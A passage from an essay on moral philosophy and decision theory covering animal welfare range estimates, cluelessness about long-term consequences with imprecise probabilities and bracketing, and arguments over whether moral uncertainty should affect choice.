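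Kosoy agrees with Demski that changes of world model are a real problem, but thinks he only hints at a solution, because he doesn't specify the language that describes events or how observations should change the values of those events. She also argues that her own theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, solves the problem without giving up utility functions, though it restricts which preferences are allowed. Demski's proposal is still useful in ethics. It lets people care about a hen's pain before anyone can define pain in physical terms, and revise their view of what pain consists of as they learn more. They still need to know how probable it is that the hen is in pain, and how much that matters.

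### Measuring how much animals can feel

Even deciding which things have welfare is difficult. As niplav points out, evolution behaves enough like an agent that we might say it has preferences, but we don't think we have an obligation to satisfy them by making as many copies of DNA as possible. For animals, there is at least a large body of evidence, which Rethink Priorities' *Welfare Range Estimates* (2023) uses to compare eleven farmed species with humans.

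An individual's welfare range is the difference between the best and worst welfare it can have at a given time. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, assumes hedonism, the view that welfare consists entirely of pleasant and unpleasant experiences. On this view, if an animal's welfare range is 0.5, or half a human's, its most intense experiences are about half as intense as a human's. Total capacity for welfare also depends on lifespan, so two such animals are not necessarily worth one person. If the animal lives for 10 years and the human for 80, the human's total capacity is 16 times as large.

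Nobody can measure the intensity of an experience directly, so the researchers looked for traits that might indicate it, such as parental care or the ability to stop doing something that no longer brings a reward. They reviewed the literature on over 90 traits. Laura Duffy, in *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, explains how they turned the results into numbers:

1. Each judgment becomes a probability that the species has the trait. "Likely yes" means somewhere between 0.75 and 1, for example, and "lean no" means 0.25 to 0.5. Unknown traits get 0.
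2. A program decides at random, using these probabilities, which traits the species has, and adds them up. Traits that the researchers are confident about count five times as much as the others. The program does this 10,000 times.
3. Eight models convert the total into a score and divide it by the score of a human, who has every trait.
4. The program adjusts the result for a 28 percent chance that the speed of an animal's vision affects how much it experiences per second.
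5. It multiplies the result by the probability that the species is sentient, meaning that it can feel anything at all.

The published figures give equal weight to the eight models and to a ninth based on the number of neurons.

| Species | Median (human = 1) | Range from 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.515 | 0.005 to 1.031 |
| Chickens | 0.332 | 0.002 to 0.869 |
| Octopuses | 0.213 | 0.004 to 1.471 |
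| Carp | 0.089 | 0 to 0.568 |
| Bees | 0.071 | 0 to 0.461 |
| Salmon | 0.056 | 0 to 0.513 |
| Crayfish | 0.038 | 0 to 0.491 |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0 to 1.149 |
| Crabs | 0.023 | 0 to 0.414 |
| Black soldier flies | 0.013 | 0 to 0.196 |
| Silkworms | 0.002 | 0 to 0.073 |

The intervals are very wide, even though they exclude uncertainty about the method itself. Calculating expected utility also requires means rather than medians. In Duffy's report, whose percentiles differ slightly from the published ones, the mean for shrimp is 0.19, more than six times the median. Shrimp rank eighth of the eleven species by median but fourth by mean, ahead of carp, bees and salmon.

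Rethink Priorities finds it implausible that bees have a larger welfare range than salmon, but kept the result because it had no principled way to correct it. Duffy's report suggests that one cause is the estimate of how likely salmon are to be sentient. The researchers began with earlier estimates for each species, and since there were none for salmon, they used those for crabs. Salmon ended up with an average probability of sentience of 0.45, against 0.88 for chickens. With the chickens' probability, the mean welfare range for salmon would rise from 0.14 to about 0.26, well above the bees' 0.15.

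Other choices matter as much. If an animal's total is half that of a human, a model that uses the total directly gives 0.5, while one that cubes it gives 0.125. Giving unknown traits a probability of 0 lowers the estimates for little-studied species. Rethink Priorities' *The Welfare Range Table* reports that evidence that an animal lacks a trait is rare, so most of the gaps reflect missing evidence. Critics reply that many of the unknown traits are probably rare among animals, so the estimates may still be too high. Rethink Priorities calls this a good objection and would accept a discount of 25 to 50 percent, but not one of 90 percent.

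### From hens to budgets

Animal welfare scientists usually use scales that only rank conditions, as Fischer notes in *Beyond ordinal scales* (2025). Such a scale can show that hens are better off outside cages, but not how many hens have to benefit to outweigh a given benefit to people. Welfare ranges are supposed to make that comparison possible.

In an example from Rethink Priorities, hens in cages are halfway from neutral to the worst welfare they can have, and hens in a cage-free system are a quarter of the way there. If a hen's welfare range is 10 percent of a human's and both ranges are centered on neutral, moving one hen for a year is worth 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025 years of healthy human life. Suppose, with invented costs, that $1,000 could either move 1,000 hens for a year or save 10 years of healthy human life. The hens should get the money if their welfare range is above 4 percent of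 a human's. At the published median estimate of that range, they gain the equivalent of 83 years, but at the 5th percentile they gain only half a year. The result also depends on where neutral falls within the range. If humans can go from −50 to 50 and hens from −9 to 1 instead of −5 to 5, the hens' range is still 10 percent of the humans', but moving one hen for a year is worth 0.045 years.

In May 2026 Rethink Priorities launched a fund that divides donations between causes, along with the Donor Compass, a tool that lets people enter their own views. *How the Donor Compass model works* (Rethink Priorities, 2026) shows how the recommendations change with those views. If animals have a weight of zero, the animal funds score zero and get nothing. In another example, the user has a credence of 0.4 in a view that gives chickens a weight of 0.4, fish 0.3, shrimp 0.1 and other invertebrates 0.05,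 and gives the rest of her credence to views on which animals don't count. The method in this example divides the budget in proportion to credence and spends each part as the corresponding view recommends, so animal funds get $40 million out of $100 million. Weights ten times smaller would give the same total, provided that animal funds still came first on that view.

The new model in Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* also separates the probability that an animal's welfare matters at all from how much it matters if it does, two numbers that the 2023 estimates multiplied together. A hen that has a 50 percent chance of feeling pain as intensely as a human, and otherwise feels none, comes to 0.5 on average, as does a hen that certainly feels pain half as intensely. But helping the first hen might achieve nothing, so a donor who dislikes risk may prefer to help the second.

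It isn't always clear which description fits. Duffy gives silkworms an average probability of sentience of 0.08. If there is a fact about whether silkworms feel anything, helping them is a gamble with a 92 percent chance of doing no good. But perhaps "feeling" is a term from our model of people that fits silkworms only partly. A silkworm would then be like the third cell in de Blanc's longer corridor, which the map divides between two old cells although it isn't really either of them. In that case 0.08 is better understood as a weight than as a probability, and helping silkworms isn't a gamble.

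A recent dispute concerns small animals. Under Rethink Priorities' announcement of the fund, a commenter objected that the lowest nonzero option in the Donor Compass quiz puts shrimp at 0.1 percent of a human. Shrimp have about a millionth as many neurons as humans, and he thinks welfare ranges could reasonably be proportional to neuron count. More generally, he suggests raising the ratio of an animal's neuron count to a human's to some power between 0 and 2. A power of 0.188 roughly reproduces the project's published figures and gives shrimp about 0.07 of a human's welfare range, while a power of 0.5 gives 0.001 and a power of 1 gives 0.000001. Rethink Priorities replied that the quiz is a simplification and that people with detailed views can enter their own weights in an advanced mode.

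The estimates for larger animals are harder to change. In a reply to *Is RP's Moral Weights Project too animal friendly*, a defender of the project pointed out that a 20 percent credence that animals have no welfare range would lower the average estimates by only a fifth, far short of a tenfold cut.

### What observation leaves open

Better research would narrow some of these intervals. Rethink Priorities gives the example of discovering that the ability to abandon an unrewarded habit has ten levels and that shrimp reach only the second. But if a hen struggles twice as hard as a salmon after the same injury, she may be in twice as much pain or just react more visibly to the same pain. Browning observes in *The problem of interspecies welfare comparisons* that welfare science has no established method for comparing measurements between individuals. According to Faunalytics' *The Challenges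 Of Making Animal Welfare Comparisons*, researchers have to assume that the animals are similar in some respect, such as the range of welfare levels open to them. More observations of struggling can't test that assumption, for much the same reason that Armstrong and Mindermann could not separate a person's goals from her mistakes by watching her behavior.

Even a perfect measure of pain would leave some moral questions open. In *New Open Access Book*, a post announcing the project's book *Weighing Animal Welfare*, Fischer stands by the claim that many farmed animals can probably feel pain not much less intense than ours. He adds that differences in capacity for welfare count as moral weights only under certain controversial assumptions. One is unitarianism, the view that equal amounts of welfare count equally, whoever has them. Someone who thinks human welfare matters more could accept every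 figure in the table and still favor the health program.

Hedonism is another such assumption. Rethink Priorities estimates that rejecting it should lower the figures for animals by about two-thirds at most, because pleasure and pain are very important on most other theories of welfare too. One commenter disagrees because he thinks that achievement, love and life itself are also good for people and that most animals may be incapable of them. Fischer answers that campaigns for hens would often still look very good if such goods made the human range 100 times as large. But with the invented costs above, they would not. Even with no new evidence about hens, their median would fall from 0.332 to about 0.003, far below the 0.04 they need.

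## Acting when most consequences are unknown

Suppose a donor knew exactly how a hen's year outside a cage compares with a year of human life. Her $1,000 would still affect far more than the hens or patients she meant to help. It would change what farms produce, what people eat and eventually who is born. She can't trace these effects, and together they probably matter more than everything she can foresee.

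### The bandit and the dog

In 2000, James Lenman used our ignorance of most consequences to argue against consequentialism. In his example, a bandit in what is now southern Germany spares a pregnant woman out of pity around 100 BC. She is a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler, so the consequences of sparing her include Hitler's crimes. Less dramatic acts also have enormous effects, because who is born depends on exactly when each couple conceives. Delaying someone by a minute can lead to the birth of a different child, who goes on to delay other people.

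The effects we can foresee are a tiny part of the total. Lenman compares us to D-Day commanders who must choose between plans for the landings and know only that one plan would lead to a dog breaking its leg. That is a reason against the plan, but an absurdly weak one, given how much else depends on the choice.

The usual reply is that the unknown effects are as likely to be good as bad, so they cancel out in expectation. Suppose an act saves one life now and is equally likely to save or cost 1,000 lives in the remote future. Its expected value is 1 + 0.5 × 1,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = 1. The agent should perform the act even though it has only an even chance of turning out better than not acting. Likewise, commanders who know nothing else should spare the dog. This reply seems to defend the use of expected value, but it doesn't help anyone who judges acts by their actual results.

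Lenman doubts that we can assign equal probabilities to outcomes just because we don't know which is more likely. The rule that we can, called the principle of indifference, gives different answers depending on how we describe the possibilities. If all we know about a cube is that its sides are at most 2 cm long, treating every length as equally likely gives a 50 percent chance that they are under 1 cm, while treating every volume as equally likely gives 12.5 percent.

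### Simple and complex cluelessness

In 2016 Hilary Greaves argued that the reply works in some cases and fails in others. Suppose you are deciding whether to help an old lady across the road. Helping her might delay a driver and so lead to the birth of a tyrant, but not helping her might do the same, and you have no more reason to expect one outcome than the other. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness. Because the two possibilities are so symmetrical, it seems reasonable to give them equal probabilities, even if the principle of indifference has problems as a general rule.

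In complex cluelessness, the agent has some reasons to think that the unforeseen effects of one act would tend to be much better than those of another, some reasons to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Saving children from malaria may increase the population, or it may lead parents to have fewer children. A larger population might speed up economic growth or put more pressure on resources. These effects are systematic, so the agent cannot assume that an equally likely opposite effect cancels each one.

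*Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* (Lewis, 2023) gives the example of choosing between the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bed nets, and Make-A-Wish, which grants wishes to seriously ill children. The nets do more good in the short run, but we know enough about the later effects to doubt that they will neatly cancel out.

### A range instead of a number

Some philosophers conclude that the evidence in such cases doesn't support any single probability. They use imprecise probabilities, which represent the agent's beliefs as a set of probability functions, each reflecting one reasonable way to weigh the evidence.

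Suppose an act would save 100 lives now and would also change the chance of an outcome in which a million more people live. The evidence shows only that this change lies somewhere between −0.001 and +0.001. The act's expected value, in lives, then runs from

100 − 0.001 × 1,000,000 = −900 to 100 + 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,100.

Doing nothing scores 0, so the act is better on some of the functions and worse on others. The two options are therefore incomparable, which is different from being equally good. If they were equally good, any improvement to the act would make it the better option. But if the act saved 150 people now, its expected value would range from −850 to 1,150 depending on the function, and the options would still be incomparable. It would have to save more than 1,000 people now to be better than doing nothing on every function.

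Two options with overlapping ranges can still be comparable. Suppose a second act saves one person now and changes the chance of the million-life outcome by the same unknown amount as the first does. Its range, −999 to 1,001, is almost the same, but the first act is 99 lives better on every function. If the two acts affect the future in unrelated ways, the difference between them runs from −1,901 to 2,099 and they are incomparable. A donor choosing between bed nets and wishes would need to know how far their remote effects coincide, which is one of the things she is clueless about.

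### Rules for choosing from a set

An agent with imprecise probabilities needs a rule that turns them into a choice.

- **Maximality** permits an option unless some alternative has a higher expected value on every function.
- **E-admissibility**, which Isaac Levi developed, permits an option only if it has the highest expected value on at least one function.
- **Maximin** tells the agent to choose the option whose lowest expected value is highest.

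Under both maximality and E-admissibility, the agent may either save the 100 people or do nothing. Under maximin, she must do nothing because the worst-case value of saving them, −900, is less than 0, and she would still have to do nothing if she could save 999 people.

With more than two options, maximality and E-admissibility can disagree. Thornley (2026), in *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*, imagines a proposition X about which the agent is almost completely clueless. She can save 100 lives if X is true, save 100 lives if X is false, or save one life for certain. If the probability of X runs from 0.005 to 0.995, the rules give these verdicts:

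| Option | Expected lives saved | Maximality | E-admissibility | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 if X is true | 0.5 to 99.5 | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 100 if X is false | 0.5 to 99.5 | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 1 for certain | 1 | Permitted | Forbidden | Required |

So maximin requires the one option that E-admissibility forbids. Thornley thinks it would be wrong to save one life for certain, since at least one of the bets is far better whatever the probability of X. If the agent also has a fair coin, she can bet on X if it lands heads and against X if it lands tails. This saves 50 lives in expectation on every probability function, so maximality now also forbids saving the one life for certain, and maximin requires betting by the coin.

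Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, worries about how much the decision rule maximality permits. The rule seems reasonable under deep uncertainty, and the indirect effects of our acts are both hugely important and very hard to assess. Together, these points conflict with many priorities of effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do as much good as they can. If funding bed nets might have worse remote effects than granting sick children's wishes, maximality lets a donor fund the wishes. Mogensen doesn't recommend this. He takes the result to show that we lack a convincing decision theory for people who care about the long-term future.

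A permissive rule can also let an agent pass up a guaranteed gain. In Adam Elga's 2010 example, someone offers her two bets on a proposition H, one after the other. On the first she loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false, and on the second she wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. Accepting both guarantees her $5. But if her probability for H ranges from 0.1 to 0.8, each bet on its own has a negative expected value for some probabilities in that range, so maximality lets her refuse each in turn. Elga concluded that rational agents have precise probabilities. Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, defend maximin against his objection. An agent who follows maximin and knows that both bets are coming can see that she would accept the second after accepting the first, so she takes both and gets $5. It is harder to see how foresight could help with remote effects,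 since nobody knows what choices are coming.

Vinding (2026), in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, blames maximality's all-or-nothing verdicts. Suppose an act would at worst add a nanosecond of torture and at best prevent a lifetime of it for a whole group. Maximality permits doing nothing, because of that nanosecond. If slight new evidence removes the nanosecond, the act suddenly becomes required. Vinding would rather let one option be better than another to some degree. If an act's expected value relative to doing nothing runs from a negative number L to a positive number H, one simple measure of this degree is

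D = (H + L) / (H − L).

For the act that saves 100 lives, D is 200 / 2,000 = 0.1, which is a slight preference for saving them. In the torture case, D is almost 1.

The formula depends heavily on the endpoints, which are the vaguest part of the agent's beliefs. If the act might lower the chance of the million-life outcome by 0.0013 instead of 0.001, L becomes −1,200 and D becomes negative. Nobody can judge a difference as small as 0.0003, yet it reverses the formula's recommendation. Vinding accepts that D can be vague, and says that options are hard to compare when it is close to zero. D may be that close to zero for most altruistic choices.

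A further problem affects the version that compares any two options by the midpoints of their ranges, because a consequence common to both options can reverse their order. Suppose four functions give A the values 1, −1, −1 and −1, and give B the values 0, 0, 0 and −2. A's midpoint is 0 and B's is −1, so A ranks higher. Now add something that neither act affects, such as the welfare of a distant galaxy, with values of −1, −1, 1 and 1. A's midpoint falls to −1 and B's rises to 0, so B ranks higher. Jesse Clifton, who has written on cluelessness, objects that a common consequence shouldn't change the order. Vinding replies that the reversal might be defensible, and that maximality has worse faults.

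### Possibilities nobody has thought of

A set of probability functions still requires a list of outcomes to assign probabilities to. Anthony DiGiovanni's series of posts *The challenge of unawareness for impartial altruist action guidance* (2025) begins from the fact that we don't have such a list. Some possible consequences have never occurred to anyone, and we have only a rough idea of many others. "Humans settle other star systems", for example, covers futures that differ enormously in value. The argument has three premises:

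1. To prefer A to B on impartial grounds, we need reason to expect that an idealized version of ourselves, with the same evidence but able to consider every consequence in full detail, would assign A the higher expected value.
2. If our understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, we have no reason to expect A's value to be higher than B's, lower or equal.
3. Our understanding of the consequences of any two acts is that coarse.

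It follows that nobody has an impartial justification for preferring any act to any other. Honesty, compassion and care for people we love still give us reasons, so not everything is permissible. DiGiovanni also accepts that there are impartial reasons on both sides of a choice, and denies only that we can say which side is stronger.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Eating a sandwich might have consequences nobody has imagined, but we understand the physical process well and have seen many people eat sandwiches safely, so we judge it safe however we fill in the details. DiGiovanni thinks that comparisons of total welfare are different, because they depend on arbitrary choices about the details and because people keep discovering reasons why apparently good acts are bad.

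One of his examples concerns an attempt to prevent AI systems from permanently taking power from humans. Suppose the attempt shifts 10 percentage points of probability from a future run by such systems to a benevolent human one, and 1 percentage point to a malevolent human one. Suppose also that the benevolent future is 10 units better than the AI-run one, and that the malevolent future is between 20 and 200 units worse than the AI-run one. The change in expected value then ranges from 0.1 × 10 − 0.01 × 200 = −1 to 0.1 × 10 − 0.01 × 20 = 0.8. Even someone who knows how the attempt changes the probabilities and how the outcomes rank can't tell whether it does more good than harm in expectation.

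DiGiovanni argues that we can't assume the possibilities we haven't thought of cancel out as they do in the old lady's case, because we know something about them. We know what kinds of considerations people have overlooked before, and each new discovery should change our expectations about the rest. These clues point in different directions, and we have no reason to think they balance exactly.

Past successes don't settle how we should act either. An altruist in 1800 who promoted peace and careful thought would probably have helped the people of the next two centuries, which suggests that we should do the same. But those centuries also brought factory farming, so it's less clear that the altruist would have done good overall if we count animals. Saving money or doing research until we know more also influences what other people do in ways we can't foresee, so waiting isn't clearly safer.

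Being clueless doesn't mean that every act has an expected value of zero. If it did, we would have nothing to lose and should act as if we weren't clueless, as some people argue. Suppose the donor gives a credence of 0.1 to a model on which an act is worth exactly 100 lives. If she gives the remaining 0.9 to a model on which it is worth nothing, the expected value is 10 lives and she should go ahead. But if she gives the 0.9 to a model on which it is worth anything from −900 to 1,100 lives, the expected value is anywhere from −800 to 1,000, and she still can't tell whether to act.

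### Setting the unknown aside

Most people would save the 100 lives and not let the million-life outcome stop them. Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, turn this intuition into a theory. DiGiovanni is one of the four authors. Bracketing means setting aside the consequences about which we are clueless and deciding on the basis of the rest. They develop two versions:

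- **Bottom-up bracketing** considers each person separately, sets aside everyone for whom it is unclear which option is better, and adds up the effects on the others.
- **Top-down bracketing** looks for the largest groups of people for whom the total effect is clearly better under one option, and goes by those groups.

The versions can conflict. Suppose the probability of rain is somewhere between 0.1 and 0.9, and the table shows how much better or worse off three people would be if the agent chose A rather than B.

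| | If it rains | If it stays dry | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dan | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Eve | 10 | −5 | −3.5 to 8.5 |
| Fay | −5 | 10 | −3.5 to 8.5 |
| Total | 4 | 4 | 4 |

It is unclear whether A is better than B for Eve, and the same is true for Fay. The bottom-up version therefore sets them aside and ranks B above A because B is better for Dan. But A produces 4 more units of total welfare than B whatever the weather, so this ranking violates statewise dominance, the principle that an option with a better outcome in every possible state is better. The top-down version considers all three people together and ranks A above B.

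*Bottom-Up Bracketing* (2026), by a pseudonymous writer, defends the bottom-up version anyway. On this view, reasons to help come from individual people, and only Dan has a clear complaint. This position is principled, but it has a drawback in this case. The agent knows that one of the two women will gain 10 and the other will lose 5, and the bottom-up version ignores this because the agent doesn't know which is which.

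Both versions can also rank options in a circle. In the next table, each "gamble" is worth 5 or −5 depending on whether a separate proposition is true. The proposition's probability is somewhere between 0.1 and 0.9, so the gamble's expected value is between −4 and 4.

| Option | Dan | Eve | Fay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Gamble | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | Gamble |
| C | Gamble | 0 | 1 |

Between A and B, only the effect on Dan is clear, and it favors A. Likewise, the only clear effect between B and C is on Eve and favors B, and the only clear effect between C and A is on Fay and favors C. An agent with these preferences might pay to exchange B for A, A for C and C for B, and end up back at B with less money. Kollin and colleagues reply that a natural extension of bracketing to sequences of choices avoids such losses.

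The most damaging objection to bracketing is that its advice can depend on how we divide up the consequences. We could count only the children whom bed nets save and conclude that the nets are good, but we could equally well count only the animals those children will eat and conclude that the nets are bad. Treating each individual as a unit rules out such convenient groupings, which is a good reason to prefer it. But bed nets probably have clear effects, good or bad, on many people in the far future. DiGiovanni doubts that we can add up those effects, so bracketing may still fail to give advice.

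Bracketing also discards evidence that is lopsided but inconclusive. If the act that saves 100 people changes the chance of the million-life outcome by somewhere between −0.01 and +0.001, its expected value runs from −9,900 to 1,100. Someone who cares about the million people should at least hesitate. Both versions of bracketing still recommend the act, because it might slightly help each of those people, and that possibility is enough to set the effects on them aside. Kollin and colleagues conclude that bracketing favors helping people in the near term over trying to shape the distant future, but examples like this suggest that the conclusion comes partly from leaving out such evidence.

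### Replies from the 2026 competition

In August 2026 the EA Forum, a website where effective altruists discuss their work, held a competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that it attracted 76 essays. Thornley won, and Vinding shared second place with *Bottom-Up Bracketing*. The judges, Mogensen, Clifton and DiGiovanni himself, held back a further prize of up to $50,000 because no entry had significantly changed their minds.

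Thornley argues that the conclusion would not follow even if all three premises were true. The coin toss has a higher expected value than the certain life on every function, so the agent can justifiably prefer it. More generally, under fairly mild conditions, if an option isn't best on any function, some lottery over the other options beats it on all of them. Thornley originally claimed that donating exactly $5 to Make-A-Wish is such an option, since no amount of reflection could show that it is better than both donating $4.99 and donating $5.01. A commenter pointed out that the three amounts might tie, and Thornley conceded that this test fails. He still thinks reflection could not show the $5 donation to be the best thing he could do, but that is much harder to check.

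He advises choosing an option that is uniquely best on some function, for example by maximizing expected value with the numbers one would give if forced to. Clifton objects that an option can be best on one function and terrible on another. He also doubts that an agent should have to prefer the coin toss, because once the coin has landed, she faces a single bet and no longer has any reason to prefer it to the certain life.

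Lewis defends precise best guesses more directly. He treats complex cluelessness as a matter of how fragile a credence is. A credence of 0.5 in a claim one has barely considered is fragile because an hour's thought may change it, unlike a credence of 0.5 that a fair coin will land heads. Suppose the agent's best guess is that saving the 100 people raises the chance of the million-life outcome by 0.0001. The act is then worth 200 lives in expectation, and she should perform it if she must decide today. If she can wait, and suspects that a week of study might change her guess to −0.0002, which would make the act worth −100 lives, she has a strong reason to study first.

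Other defenders of best guesses argue that we can't know how much we have overlooked about sandwiches either, and that forecasters have done better than chance on political questions that also involve unforeseen possibilities. If predictability is a matter of degree, they see no reason why guesses should become worthless at some point. DiGiovanni replies that success at forecasting elections is weak evidence of success at forecasting the fate of the universe, and that our hunches may reflect which considerations happened to occur to us. But since the agent has to do something, even a slight tendency to guess correctly would be worth following. The dispute is therefore about whether we have reason to think we have that tendency, when nobody can check a forecast about total welfare.

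Kokko (2026), in *The Cluelessness Horizon Argument*, denies that impartiality requires so much. He argues that beyond a certain horizon, we can't make meaningful guesses about what our acts will do. Those effects matter, but they can't guide us any more than events we can't influence. Ignoring them isn't favoritism towards people nearby, because we would take them into account if we could. This answers the charge of partiality well, but Kokko is less successful at locating the horizon. He would exclude any effect to which we can't assign a meaningful likelihood, but the example with the lopsided range shows that we can have relevant evidence about an effect without being able to put a usable number on its likelihood.

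In *Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare*, Aitchison (2026) objects to starting from a comparison of total welfare. He considers giving £1,000 to a malaria charity. The cost to him is a modest reason against it, and the good chance of preventing a child's illness or death is a strong reason for it. The effects on animals may be a very large reason against it, but he can't tell how large. Aitchison thinks the reason to help the child remains even if he can't reach an overall verdict. DiGiovanni can agree with all of this, since he never denied that such reasons exist. A commenter asked Aitchison how to decide when our reasons can't be weighed, and his essay gives no rule for that.

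*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, a post from outside the competition, compares the problem to radical skepticism. Someone who doubts that the external world exists can reject any proof we offer, but we still believe in tables. Perhaps we can also be confident that saving children makes the world better, even if we can't convince a determined doubter. The comparison would be decisive against anyone who demanded proof, but DiGiovanni asks only for some reason to expect one total to be higher than another. The cases also differ because we can see tables but have never seen the total consequences of an act.

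## Whether uncertainty about morality should affect choice

The donor who cannot foresee what her gift will do is unsure about facts. Someone who knew every effect of a gift could still be unsure how much each effect matters, like Alice with her £20. Many philosophers think that people should allow for this moral uncertainty when they choose. Externalists disagree, because they hold that what a person ought to do depends on which moral theory is true, not on how likely she thinks each theory is.

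An externalist can accept that uncertainty about facts affects what a person should do. She can agree, for example, that Jill should prescribe the safe drug, because Jill is uncertain only about what the drugs will do. The dispute is about whether uncertainty about morality should affect choice in the same way.

### Susan's two patients

MacAskill and colleagues argue that uncertainty about morality should affect choice, using a moral version of Jill's case. Susan is a doctor with one vial of a drug and two dying patients, Anne, a human, and Charlotte, a chimpanzee. The whole vial would either save Anne but leave her with a disability, at half her healthy level of welfare, or cure Charlotte completely. Half the vial would bring either patient to slightly less than half of full welfare. Susan thinks a chimpanzee's welfare is equally likely to count for nothing or to count as much as a human's.

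| Option | Choiceworthiness if only humans count | Choiceworthiness if both count equally | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to Anne | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Split the drug | 49 | 98 | 73.5 |
| All to Charlotte | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Splitting the drug is slightly wrong on both theories, but it seems reckless to do anything else. If so, the "ought" in "Susan ought to split the drug" can't be the "ought" of either theory. MacAskill and colleagues suggest that it describes what a rational and morally conscientious person with Susan's credences would do. Such a person prefers right acts to wrong ones and cares more about avoiding serious wrongs than minor ones.

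In a variation of the case, Susan knows that she will later think hard about the value of animals, and for $5 she can read a letter from her future self explaining the conclusion. Surely she should buy it. Yet on either theory, the best course is to treat the right patient and keep the $5, so an externalist has trouble explaining why she should pay.

A simpler case needs no numbers. Jane would enjoy foie gras and vegetarian risotto equally. She thinks animal welfare probably has no moral value, but she isn't sure. The risotto is better if animals matter and just as good if they don't, so it seems she should order the risotto.

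### Blame, fetishism and comparison

In 2015, Elizabeth Harman objected that moral ignorance does not excuse people as factual ignorance does. We don't blame a nurse who gives a patient poison from a mislabeled bottle, but we do blame a murderer who believes murder is his duty. Harman argues that if what people ought to do depended on their moral beliefs, the murderer would have an excuse too. She explains that people show they care about something such as a victim's suffering partly by recognizing that it makes an act wrong. Someone who thinks a wrong act is required therefore cares too little about what makes it wrong.

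MacAskill and colleagues agree that certainty alone excuses nobody, and that Hitler would be to blame even if he was certain he was right. They think Susan is different because she has considered all the evidence and arguments she could find. But that answer would also excuse anyone who inquired just as carefully and reached a monstrous conclusion. It is safer to separate the two judgments, as Feldman did for expected utility, so that we can say a person chose sensibly given her moral beliefs and still blame her for holding them. This weakens the link between the second "ought" and blame, but Susan still needs to know what to do with the vial.

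Brian Weatherson objects to the motive that weighing moral theories by their probability seems to require. He thinks a good person wants to help her friend or relieve someone's pain, and he considers wanting to do the right thing, whatever that turns out to be, a fetish for rightness. The usual illustration is Huckleberry Finn, whom we admire for ignoring his belief that he ought to turn in Jim, an escaped slave, and protecting him out of friendship.

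People can care both about rightness itself and about what makes acts right. MacAskill and colleagues think that someone who cared only about rightness would be deficient, but so would someone who was unmoved by coming to believe that her conduct was wrong. They and Andrew Sepielli also point out that Weatherson accepts that a person may avoid an act because it might be cowardly or might be free riding. If so, someone who is sure that compassion is a virtue but unsure whether machismo is a virtue or a vice has a reason to choose the compassionate act over the macho one, and she need not think about rightness as such. Huck's case shows that good people sometimes act well against their moral beliefs, but it doesn't show that those beliefs never bear on what anyone should do.

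Weatherson also argues from self-interest. Bob can visit an art gallery on his way home without giving anything up. He knows that the art is beautiful but that he won't enjoy it, and he thinks it unlikely that appreciating beauty is good for him in itself. Weatherson sees no mistake in going straight home, even though the gallery might do Bob some good. MacAskill and colleagues reply that Bob would give something up, because he could spend that dull hour on something he enjoys. If two routes home were equally long and easy, and only one passed beautiful buildings, they think he should take that one. Their other example, about Charlie, is harder to dismiss. Charlie is fairly sure that only pleasure matters, and someone offers him a slightly more pleasant life inside a machine that simulates experiences. If he accepts and is wrong about pleasure, he will lose real friendship and achievement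 for a little extra pleasure, so accepting seems too risky.

Brian Hedden's more technical objection starts from the view that the only promising way to allow for moral doubt is to average over theories. Averaging requires comparing the size of a difference in one theory with the size of a difference in another, and he argues that nobody can do this in general. Even if he is right, Jane can choose the risotto without this comparison, and Susan's two theories have a common unit because they agree about the value of Anne's welfare. At most, his argument limits how often an agent can average, and MacAskill and colleagues have proposed other rules for theories that supply less information.

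Robinson, in *Is Normative Uncertainty Irrelevant If Your Descriptive Uncertainty Depends on It?*, mentions a further reason for treating moral and descriptive uncertainty differently: people can know moral truths by thought alone. But the same is true of mathematical truths, such as whether P equals NP, and a bank choosing a cipher should still allow for both answers to that question.

### An angel at the door

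Externalists can reply that they don't share these intuitions about Susan and Jane. Podgorski, in *Normative Uncertainty and the Dependence Problem*, describes a case that is harder to dismiss. An angel gives Heloise a box for her birthday and tells her that opening it will make something very good happen. She knows that the angel is honest and understands perfectly what is good. From a squeal inside, she can tell that the box contains one of two rare creatures, an azzip or a buzzip. Heloise divides her credence equally between two theories of value.

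| | If Theory A is true | If Theory B is true |
|---|---|---|
| Value of releasing an azzip | 1 | −2 |
| Value of releasing a buzzip | −2 | 1 |
| Creature in the angel's box | Azzip | Buzzip |
| Value of opening the box | 1 | 1 |
| Value of leaving it closed | 0 | 0 |

Opening the box is better on both theories, so Heloise knows that she should open it. Suppose that Theory A is true. An externalist who maximizes expected value takes the values from Theory A and the probabilities from Heloise, who thinks each creature equally likely. Opening the box then scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5, and leaving it closed scores 0. The externalist rule therefore requires Heloise to leave the box closed, which she knows is morally worse than opening it.

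A different attitude to risk wouldn't help. If an honest devil had brought the box and promised that opening it would do harm, Heloise would still think each creature equally likely. Any rule that depends only on the true values and those probabilities must give the same answer for both boxes, so it is wrong about one of them.

Podgorski shows that many rules that allow for moral doubt make the same mistake. If Heloise calculates an expected value on each theory, using a probability of 0.5 for each creature, she gets −0.5 both times, so the average is also −0.5. The remedy is to calculate each theory's expected value using the probabilities she would have if that theory were true. The angel's box then scores 1 and the devil's scores −2. An externalist can't use this remedy, because it relies on Heloise's credences in the theories.

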